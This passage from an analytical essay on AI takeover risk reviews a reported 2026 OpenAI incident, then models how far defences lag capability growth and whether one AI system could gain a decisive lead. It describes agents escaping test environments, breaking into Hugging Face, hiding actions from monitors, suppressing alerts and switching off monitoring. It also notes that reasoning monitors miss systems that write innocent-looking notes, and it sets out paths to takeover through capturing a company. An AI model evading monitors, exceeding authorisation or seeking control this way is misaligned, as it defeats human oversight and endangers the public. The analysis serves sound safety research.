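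The escape on 20 September happened about three weeks later. California alleges that nothing stopped the training run automatically and that it continued for two hours before a person stepped in. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the alert for this run was one of those, the response took about four times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

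OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model wasn't good enough at keeping to what users had authorised. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, which is evidence that companies don't always ignore warnings. However, each delay was short, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it.

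Governments have taken longer to respond. Fifteen American states told OpenAI in early August to keep its records of the attack, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack and wants a judge to make the company change how it works, but a court could take a long time to decide.

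On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (September 2026). In October, an Australian parliamentary committee proposed firmer measures that would place independent experts inside leading AI companies and give security agencies early access to new models. Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to allow that access, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

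These responses show that a failure can get governments to act even if it kills nobody. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor, yet within about two months his government had promised a regulator and started work on a possible new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. But as of late November, none of the official responses had forced a company to stop or delay anything. Whether governments are responding too slowly depends on how fast AI systems are improving.

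### Holding against stronger systems

The message board was rebuilt to repair its flaws, but the repair failed against agents no more capable than the ones that had made it necessary. Fixing the flaws a system has used can stop it from using them again, but a better hacker will find others, so the most useful responses don't depend on knowing which flaw comes next.

OpenAI has tried some of these. During the September pause, it cut its research systems off from the internet, then had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before training resumed. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring about systems like those used in the test, but a stronger system could exploit harder routes.

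METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but as of October they had not yet verified this.

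Much of OpenAI's new protection comes from software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm if the model seems to be planning something forbidden. Tested on records of the July attack, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the July agents wrote down what they were doing in great detail, and a system that reasoned without writing, or that had learned to write innocent-looking notes, would be much harder to catch. Bonta has also pointed to OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

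Training a model to behave better could be more durable, because the training stays with the model wherever it is used. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber, a security research model trained to attack only targets a researcher has authorised. Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the company based a safety test for it on the July attack. A model might, however, learn to avoid that situation and still misbehave in one that looks different. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble July's, and says it is working on more general methods.

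On 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had released publicly with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that the company had expanded monitoring because of this. OpenAI's defences are almost certainly better than they were in July. But they now have to contain a model that is probably more capable than the one that broke into Hugging Face, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the margin has shrunk.

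## How the margin over people and institutions changes as AI progress speeds up

AI systems keep improving while people build defences against them. A defence that takes a year to build mainly protects people against the systems that existed when work on it began. The faster AI progresses, the further those systems fall behind the newest ones.

### The lag formula

Suppose an AI capability doubles every D months, and the defending side can handle only systems as capable as those of L months ago. The capability doubles L/D times during that lag, so the newest systems exceed what the defending side can handle by a factor of

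2^(L/D)

The table gives this factor for three doubling times. All three are estimates for METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete.

| Lag (L) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 295 |

The same 12-month lag leaves defenders behind by a factor of about 3 at the slowest of these rates and 17 at the fastest.

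If the lag (L) and the doubling time (D) both stay constant, the defending side stays behind by the same factor every year. The factor grows if the doubling time shrinks or the lag lengthens. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 89 days, the defending side would have to cut its lag from 12 months to five to keep the factor at about 3.

The capability margin also depends on defensive resources that don't need to keep up with AI progress, so a factor of 17 in some capability doesn't measure the margin by itself. Suppose each doubling in capability is worth 100 points on the chess rating scale, and a misaligned system would be 600 points behind if defences were fully up to date (both numbers are invented). If defences lagged by 12 months, the system would have about an 8% chance of success if capability doubled every seven months, 15% if it doubled every four months, and 25% if it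 doubled every 89 days. The defending side would still be the favourite in each case, but the risk at the fastest rate would be about three times the risk at the slowest.

### Delays that shrink and delays that stay

Faster technological progress would change little if everything else sped up equally, but people don't think or learn any faster to match it, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this mismatch asymmetric acceleration, and illustrates it by squeezing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. In another version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only 100 minutes a day.

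Some delays come from rules that made sense at an ordinary pace. The American medicines regulator met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Communication between organisations also takes time. Australia's government learned of the 2026 Medicare breach at least ten weeks late. With a doubling time of 89 days, that delay alone allows growth by a factor of 1.7.

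Other delays shrink as AI improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as computer security, because AI can speed up both. Biology is different because, although AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

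A small change to the formula allows for both kinds of delay. Let the lag be H + cD, where H is the part that runs at human pace and cD is the part that shrinks in step with the doubling time. The factor becomes

2^(c + H/D)

If H is zero, the factor is always 2^c, however fast AI improves. If c is 1 and H is three months, the factor is 2.7 when AI doubles every seven months and 3.4 when it doubles every four, so moderately faster progress makes little difference. If progress were ten times faster than the four-month rate, with a doubling every 12 days, the factor would be about 360, nearly all of it because of the three months. The slowest human step therefore matters more as progress speeds up, even if AI does everything else.

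H may also grow. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research themselves, they could lose the expertise and opportunities they need to find and fix problems.

### Longer tasks are not more strategic power

Putting task length into the formula doesn't give a ratio of power, even though task length is the capability with the best-known doubling time. A system that has gone from one-hour programming tasks to 17-hour ones can do about two days of a programmer's work unaided, but it hasn't become 17 times better at keeping an army loyal or at hiding from the police.

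Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so. An AI system can test a change to a training program, see whether the program runs faster and learn from the result without human help. It has no comparable way to practise running a company for ten years, and a shortage of suitable data might hold it back at such tasks long after it had surpassed people at writing algorithms.

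But narrow skills can still be dangerous. Success at hacking is also easy to check, and hacking could matter a great deal to a misaligned system. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress on tasks like these might eventually spill over into harder ones. It makes sense to estimate D and L separately for each skill a plan requires. If a plan needs both hacking and persuasion, and only hacking is improving quickly, persuasion may soon limit the plan's margin.

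### Fast and slow takeoff

The formula assumes smooth progress. Bostrom's takeover scenario and much of Yudkowsky's writing involve a takeoff so fast that people have no time to react. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI transforms the world before the most powerful systems exist. The blog Astral Codex Ten says the first camp expects AI's rise to be "sudden, singular, and catastrophic" and the second expects it to be "gradual, multipolar, and potentially survivable".

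The best-known argument for a sudden jump in AI capabilities is an analogy with humans, who rose to dominance rapidly after a fairly small change in the brain. A new kind of AI might outperform current methods just as abruptly, in which case trends in today's systems would be a poor guide.

In a fast takeoff, the margin at deployment could be enormous, because defenders would have prepared only for much weaker systems. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and defences lag by a year, so the capability is 8 times what the defences were built for. A single discovery worth two years of ordinary progress would suddenly raise that factor to 512. The first misaligned system able to attempt a takeover might already be far above the threshold for winning, and people would have had no weaker system to practise against.

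A system of a given ability would have a smaller margin if deployed during a slow takeoff than if dropped into an unprepared world, because people would already have experience with slightly weaker systems, laws that dealt with them, and AI tools of their own. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a personal wiki page about the debate, guesses that even Christiano would expect one system to dominate suddenly in an unprepared world. If so, part of the disagreement is about what the world will look like when very capable systems arrive, not about what those systems could do.

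"Slow" is a misleading word, however. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled a takeoff he considered gradual and estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them. He thought vastly superhuman systems would follow within one to 12 months. He measured the gap between the 20% and 100% levels in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and his central guess was a factor of around 10,000. Spread evenly over three years, that is a doubling every 2.7 months, so a 12-month lag would mean a factor of about 22, which is higher than any in the table's 12-month row.

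Some of Davidson's dates now look wrong, such as his expectation that investors would start investing heavily in AI around 2034. His model also depends on how easily very many AI researchers could divide up their work, and on how often they would have to wait for new chips or for slow humans. If these bottlenecks are severe enough, the rapid final stage doesn't happen.

The wiki also describes a combination of the two views, in which a slow takeoff becomes fast when AI systems pass some level of general ability. People would have plenty of warning that AI was important, and governments would have time to pass laws. But safety methods tested on weaker systems might not work on the more capable ones, and the margin could still jump at the end.

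Events up to 2026 fit the early part of Christiano's account quite well, though they don't rule out a jump later. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, even though they still fail at many things people can do. Governments also began arguing about AI long before any system could take over.

### How fast progress is now

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably slightly too short.

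Forecasters who use METR's data mostly put the current doubling time at about four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his estimate from 5.5 months to four, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo admits that the trend "has its flaws" but considers it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming.

When METR published its 16-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If the doubling time is four months, the best system would go from 16 hours to over 60 in about eight months, and METR's current tasks could not reliably distinguish it from a 30-hour system. So the doubling time is least certain for the newest systems, which matter most.

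Another measure, the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score. It shows fast progress but no recent acceleration. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. But the pace seems to have levelled off at around 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight Epoch published in September 2026.

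That steadiness is surprising, because people who build AI report large gains from using it. Cunningham and colleagues note that technical workers whom METR surveyed estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and that Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview gave a figure of roughly four. They consider the sizes of these gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, so a fourfold gain in productivity might produce less than a twofold gain in progress.

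### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

If AI assistance doubled the speed of progress once, D would halve and then stay constant. A larger danger for the defending side is a feedback loop that keeps reducing D, in which better AI does better research, which produces even better AI.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. New ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to grow just to keep progress steady. They roughly estimate that it has to grow by 15% for each further point on Epoch's index. If each point made AI research at least 15% more productive, progress could keep accelerating even without more researchers or chips. They estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration, but the gain seems to be rising.

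The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. Published estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the 15% threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If they were improving 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

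An acceleration might also be short-lived. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that step became instantaneous, training would still take 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues think such bottlenecks are likely, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

Chan and colleagues similarly believe that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the level needed for an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less, but is probably approaching it. Their September 2026 paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

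They also consider what might happen once AI had fully automated the research. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that the growing supply of AI researchers would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If that continued and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the lag formula, a four-month doubling time would shrink to 12 days, and a one-month delay would multiply the margin by nearly six.

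The assumption that nothing else got in the way is a large one. Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that can last three months or more. The evidence on computing power is mixed. Software improvements alone might cause an explosion if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but probably can't if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

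In April 2026 Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to replace a leading developer's software engineers by mid-2028, a year and a half earlier than he had expected three months before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update is a forecast, and the same forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later.

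### What narrows the margin

The lag formula depends only on the ratio of L to D, so halving the lag reduces the factor as much as making the doubling time twice as long. With a 12-month lag and a four-month doubling time, either change would reduce the factor from 8 to about 2.8.

Slower training affects D. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres. A temporary pause gives defenders time to catch up with systems that have stopped improving. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would cut a factor of 8 to about 6.3 if defenders used every day of it and no other company's systems improved meanwhile. A government could also abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except one it favours.

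Early access shortens the lag, L. If the people who protect banks and power grids could use a new model two months before anyone else, a 12-month lag would become ten, and the factor would fall from 8 to 5.7. This helps most against criminals who have to wait for the model's release, and less if the model itself is misaligned, because its developer may already have been using it internally for months. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider having independent evaluators test such systems before a company uses them internally.

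Faster institutions reduce H, the part of the lag that AI can't shorten by itself. Much of the work of making them faster has to happen in advance, since passing a law or building a vaccine factory can take years. A government can write an emergency plan now, decide who may order a shutdown, and change the notice periods that would delay an urgent meeting. AI could help officials analyse events and draft responses, but people would still have to understand the choices before making them.

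Using AI for defence shortens nearly every part of the lag. AI can find flaws in software, monitor other AI systems and help to design treatments. But as AI takes over more of the defenders' work, the margin depends increasingly on whether those systems do it honestly.

### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

In 2026 EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, published a mathematical model of that problem. It divides the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI into cooperative labour, which helps make future systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to make its successors uncooperative as well. The model tracks how the uncooperative share changes as AI labour grows.

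The main variables, with EleutherAI's central values, are:

- **u**, the uncooperative share of AI labour, which starts at 5%.
- **h**, human labour as a multiple of AI labour. It starts at 5 and shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows.
- **k**, or leakage, the proportion of work by people and cooperative systems that accidentally makes new systems uncooperative. It is 0.062.
- **p**, how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. It is 1, so neither has an advantage.
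- **f**, the proportion of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. It starts at about 0.28.

In each period, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

(1 − f) × [k(1 − u + h) + p × u]

Dividing this by all the new labour gives the share that u moves towards. When p is 1, the total is 1 + h minus a little work that safety filters discard. With the starting values, new uncooperative labour is 0.72 × (0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05), or about 0.30, out of 5.92. This is 5.1%, so the share hardly changes at first.

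The uncooperative share begins to rise as human labour becomes less important. With the same parameter values but no human labour, about 8% of new labour is uncooperative, because the existing uncooperative systems now have more influence on their successors. If developers kept fixing 28% of misbehaviour, the share would level off at around 16%. But in the model, uncooperative systems also work on evading detection, and each unit of their labour is twice as effective at this as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring. This lowers the proportion of misbehaviour that developers fix to about 19%, and the uncooperative share settles at roughly 25%.

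EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Fairly small changes can move the result across it. Halving the leakage or making uncooperative labour 30% worse at reproducing itself would bring the share below 10%. Developers could also achieve this by roughly tripling their monitoring effort or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Faster fixing alone could never get the share below about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. If leakage is somewhat above the central estimate, however, uncooperative labour takes over the whole pool.

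Most of these values are educated guesses. The initial 5% comes from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and an assumption that developers notice half of all misbehaviour. The model also assumes that every kind of misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. EleutherAI ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and the share stayed below 10% in 35% of them.

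A low rate of observed misbehaviour is only mildly reassuring in these runs. The share eventually stayed below 10% in 60% of cases where the rate was no higher than today's when AI and human labour became equally important, compared with 29% of cases where the rate was higher. For every good path, there was a bad one with almost the same observed misbehaviour.

EleutherAI's model ends up in the same place whatever the speed of takeoff, because it measures time in doublings of AI labour instead of months. Monitoring, evasion and the replacement of old systems all speed up together, so a fast takeoff goes through the same stages as a slow one in less time. This is like setting H, the human part of the lag, to zero, which keeps the factor at 2^c, so the result only seems to contradict the lag formula. EleutherAI points out that speed would matter again if any of these processes ran on calendar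 time. Some do, since a safety team still has to meet, argue and decide, so the model probably understates the danger of fast progress.

The 25% is the share of work that AI systems do uncooperatively, not the probability of a takeover. Even one system could do some tasks cooperatively and others not. The figure in the model would be the same whether the uncooperative work consisted of thousands of unrelated cases of cheating, by systems that share no goal and never try to gain power, or came from systems all working towards the same takeover.

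The model also leaves out whether any system would attempt a takeover and whether the attempt would succeed. It doesn't let people change course either, although a developer that found a quarter of its AI labour uncooperative would presumably respond. The 65% of runs that went above 10% isn't a probability of takeover, because EleutherAI chose the 10% threshold for convenience and partly guessed the values used in the runs.

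The share does affect the capability margin indirectly. If a company relied on AI to monitor its systems, fix their flaws and train their successors, and a quarter of that work came from uncooperative AI, its defences would be much weaker than it thought. In terms of the lag formula, they might be months further behind than its managers believed.

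## How far one system can lead other AI systems, and whether the others would resist it

A misaligned system would also face other AI systems, some perhaps nearly as capable. If those systems resisted it, its capability margin could be negative even if people alone had no chance of stopping it. If they stood aside or joined in, a tiny lead over them might be enough.

### Kokotajlo's case for a short lead

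Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect a slow takeoff often think no project could get that far ahead, because many projects would improve together and the others could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's prediction of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still saw a more than 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

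His argument starts with military history. He rates countries on the chess rating scale, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland. He thinks it was also about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910, so it would probably have won a war against that world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in that era, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

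Kokotajlo thinks the leader could keep its lead without innovating faster than everyone else put together, because every project can use all the public ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones and the runner-up has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,050, even if the rest of the world produces far more new ideas than either of them. The leader therefore works slightly faster than any single rival, and its stock of secrets grows faster too.

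This works only if the leader can keep its secrets and doesn't need to sell them. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to manage both for several years, because investors already tolerated huge losses and people would not leak secrets a hundred times as fast just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build an atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company. Rivals could pool their research, but a successful coalition might then gain the advantage itself.

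### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused how many secret ideas a leader has with how long its rivals would need to catch up.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a month, so the leader is three months ahead. If shared progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, and the same 30 ideas put the leader only nine days ahead. Even if the leader doubled its lead to 60 ideas, it would be only 18 days ahead.

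Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. If every project hoards all its ideas, the distance between the cars grows but the gap stays at three seconds. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. A project that depends on public research for most of its progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

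A lead of a fixed number of months is a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, a system three months ahead of its rival is 1.7 times as capable (2^(3/4)). If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes it 8 times as capable (2^3).

The nine-day lead falls between these cases. If progress is ten times faster, the four-month doubling time shrinks to 12 days, and a nine-day lead again makes the leader 1.7 times as capable. Faster shared progress therefore leaves the leader's advantage unchanged, rather than multiplying it as Kokotajlo originally expected. When a reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on ideas rather than time, he agreed that it might and called his model "a bit janky".

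A leader's prospects depend heavily on how much of its progress it makes by itself. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Automated research could bring a company closer to that level, since a company whose AI researchers were much better than anyone else's would learn less from public papers. He also still expects leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, which helps the leader, but he isn't sure this would outweigh the effect of leads getting shorter in time.

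### Davidson's model of outgrowing the world

Economic growth could also widen a lead. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility, which he calls speculative. It interests him partly because a country could come to dominate the world this way without attacking anyone.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, which means that two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this could change once AI can do all mental and physical work. Countries could then use their output to make more workers, in the form of robots and computers, and those workers would produce still more output. In his model, a bigger economy therefore grows faster. An economy of initial size Y0 reaches, at time t, a size of

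Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where k determines how quickly growth feeds on itself. With k = 0.01, economies of 60 and 40 reach 150 and 67 at t = 1, so the larger one's share of the total rises from 60% to 69%. At t = 1.5 they reach 600 and 100, and its share is 86%. The formula makes the larger economy infinite at about t = 1.67, so it can describe growth only until some resource runs out. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

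Trade changes which economies should be compared. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves and cut it off, their combined output in the model would grow from 75 to 300 by t = 1, while US output would grow only from 25 to 33. The US share of world output would fall to 10%. A country or trading bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than 50% of world output.

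America and its allies already produce more than half of world output. America alone might pass half through its lead in AI. The Industrial Revolution is a precedent, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during it. America's 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output rose that much, from 1:3 to 8:3, America would produce about 73% of the total.

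No country makes everything it needs, and rebuilding the supply chain for computer chips would be very expensive. Davidson doesn't think this would necessarily stop a determined leader. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. Once economies could double in weeks, the country would also recover quickly.

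He is much less sure how to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Copying a discovery is easier than making one, which helped Japan and China grow faster than America for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even a graph of how its performance improved with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also rent a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

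Much of the production would probably happen abroad anyway. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside America, so American AI companies would compete to sell them advice. If a German factory used American AI to build robots, those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would reduce its own companies' sales. He thinks such an effort is most likely if America and its allies extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power might also try it.

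A single company would have a harder time. Suppose it had the only frontier AI, $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before its rivals caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake it ($1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion). Davidson initially estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first. Even then, the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

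### RAND's decisive economic advantage

Several weaker effects can also sustain a lead by reinforcing one another. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two competing blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time.

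In his model, people who use AI more widely gain experience that helps to improve it, and better AI gets more use. If these are the only two effects, and the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20% a year without the other, both gaps grow when the product of the two effects' strengths is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gaps therefore close if each effect has a strength of 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grow if each has a strength of 0.3 (a product of 0.09). The income from a lead can also pay for more hardware, which widens the lead further.

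Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. In about 20% of them, the blocs converged. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the lead reinforced itself but grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. One value determines whether a lead in AI quality widens or shrinks by itself. He drew it evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in nearly two-thirds of the runs, and those runs produced about 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

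His comparison of responses depends less on how often each kind of run occurs. He let the follower wait until the leader was five times as rich, then restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its construction of new hardware. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented about two-thirds of the hundredfold gaps when AI quality was not pulling ahead by itself, but only 6% when it was.

### From countries to AI systems

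Neither model includes a misaligned system. Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and that nobody loses control of it, and Davidson focuses on what governments would do with their lead. Their distinction between leads that grow by themselves and leads that shrink still applies to AI systems, but some of their conclusions don't.

Unlike a country, which owns its factories, a misaligned system runs on machines that somebody else owns and can switch off. To benefit from economic growth, it would have to go unnoticed inside a company or country, or gain control of one. Kokotajlo imagines something similar, in which AI systems take over the company that built them and the company then gains control of its government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", rather than by fighting the American army.

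The spread of technology holds back a leading country, but it could help a leading AI system. A country that copies the leader's technology becomes a stronger rival, whereas someone who steals a misaligned model and runs it creates another copy of the same system, possibly with the same goals.

A commenter on the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested half of world output as an upper limit on what a takeover would require, because an AI system that controlled that much could probably win by military force alone. A system might succeed with far less by using persuasion or exploiting a weakness nobody had noticed. A lower limit is harder to find, since Cortés began his conquest with about 500 men.

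Davidson also notes that members of a winning coalition could turn on each other, a problem that AI systems would share with countries. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or reliable promises could hold a bloc together. A group of AI systems planning a takeover would need something similar, since any member could be excluded next.

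### How long leads last today

Publicly known models currently hold the lead only briefly. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at a little over three months.

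How long a model stays on top doesn't directly measure how far ahead it is. In that report's accompanying table, which runs to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and would amount to about a week of progress at the roughly 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since April 2024. A company can also overtake its own earlier model. GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and scored over three points more, but that gain doesn't measure OpenAI's lead over its competitors.

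Models that anyone can download, called "open-weight" models, are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best private models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. It had earlier measured a gap of three months, or about 7 points. The gap in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

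These lags are hard to measure. At 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months of progress, not four, so one index can give two different lengths for the same lead. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not. If Epoch's figure were too low by the same factor, the open models would be nearly eight months behind.

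It is also hard to say when a gap existed. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which passed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That gap could describe the race when o1-preview appeared or when R1 caught up. Nobody can measure today's lead this way until a rival has closed it.

The table below shows how much more capable the leader would be for leads of roughly these lengths, if they stayed fixed in time.

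| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 128 times |

At today's pace, even the longest of these leads looks small compared with the advantages Kokotajlo and Davidson have in mind. The last column would matter if AI research sped up greatly and the leader kept its discoveries to itself.

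Published figures also miss some of the models that matter most. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four tests, so a system that few outsiders can use may not have a score. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. A model's lead may also begin months before its release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after release, the company was seven months ahead of open-weight models when it began using the model.

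Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public had access to it. In June 2026, while access was still restricted, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them all. The lead seems to have helped defenders, but a misaligned model with the same skills and head start could have kept the flaws secret for its own use.

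### Four kinds of decisive advantage

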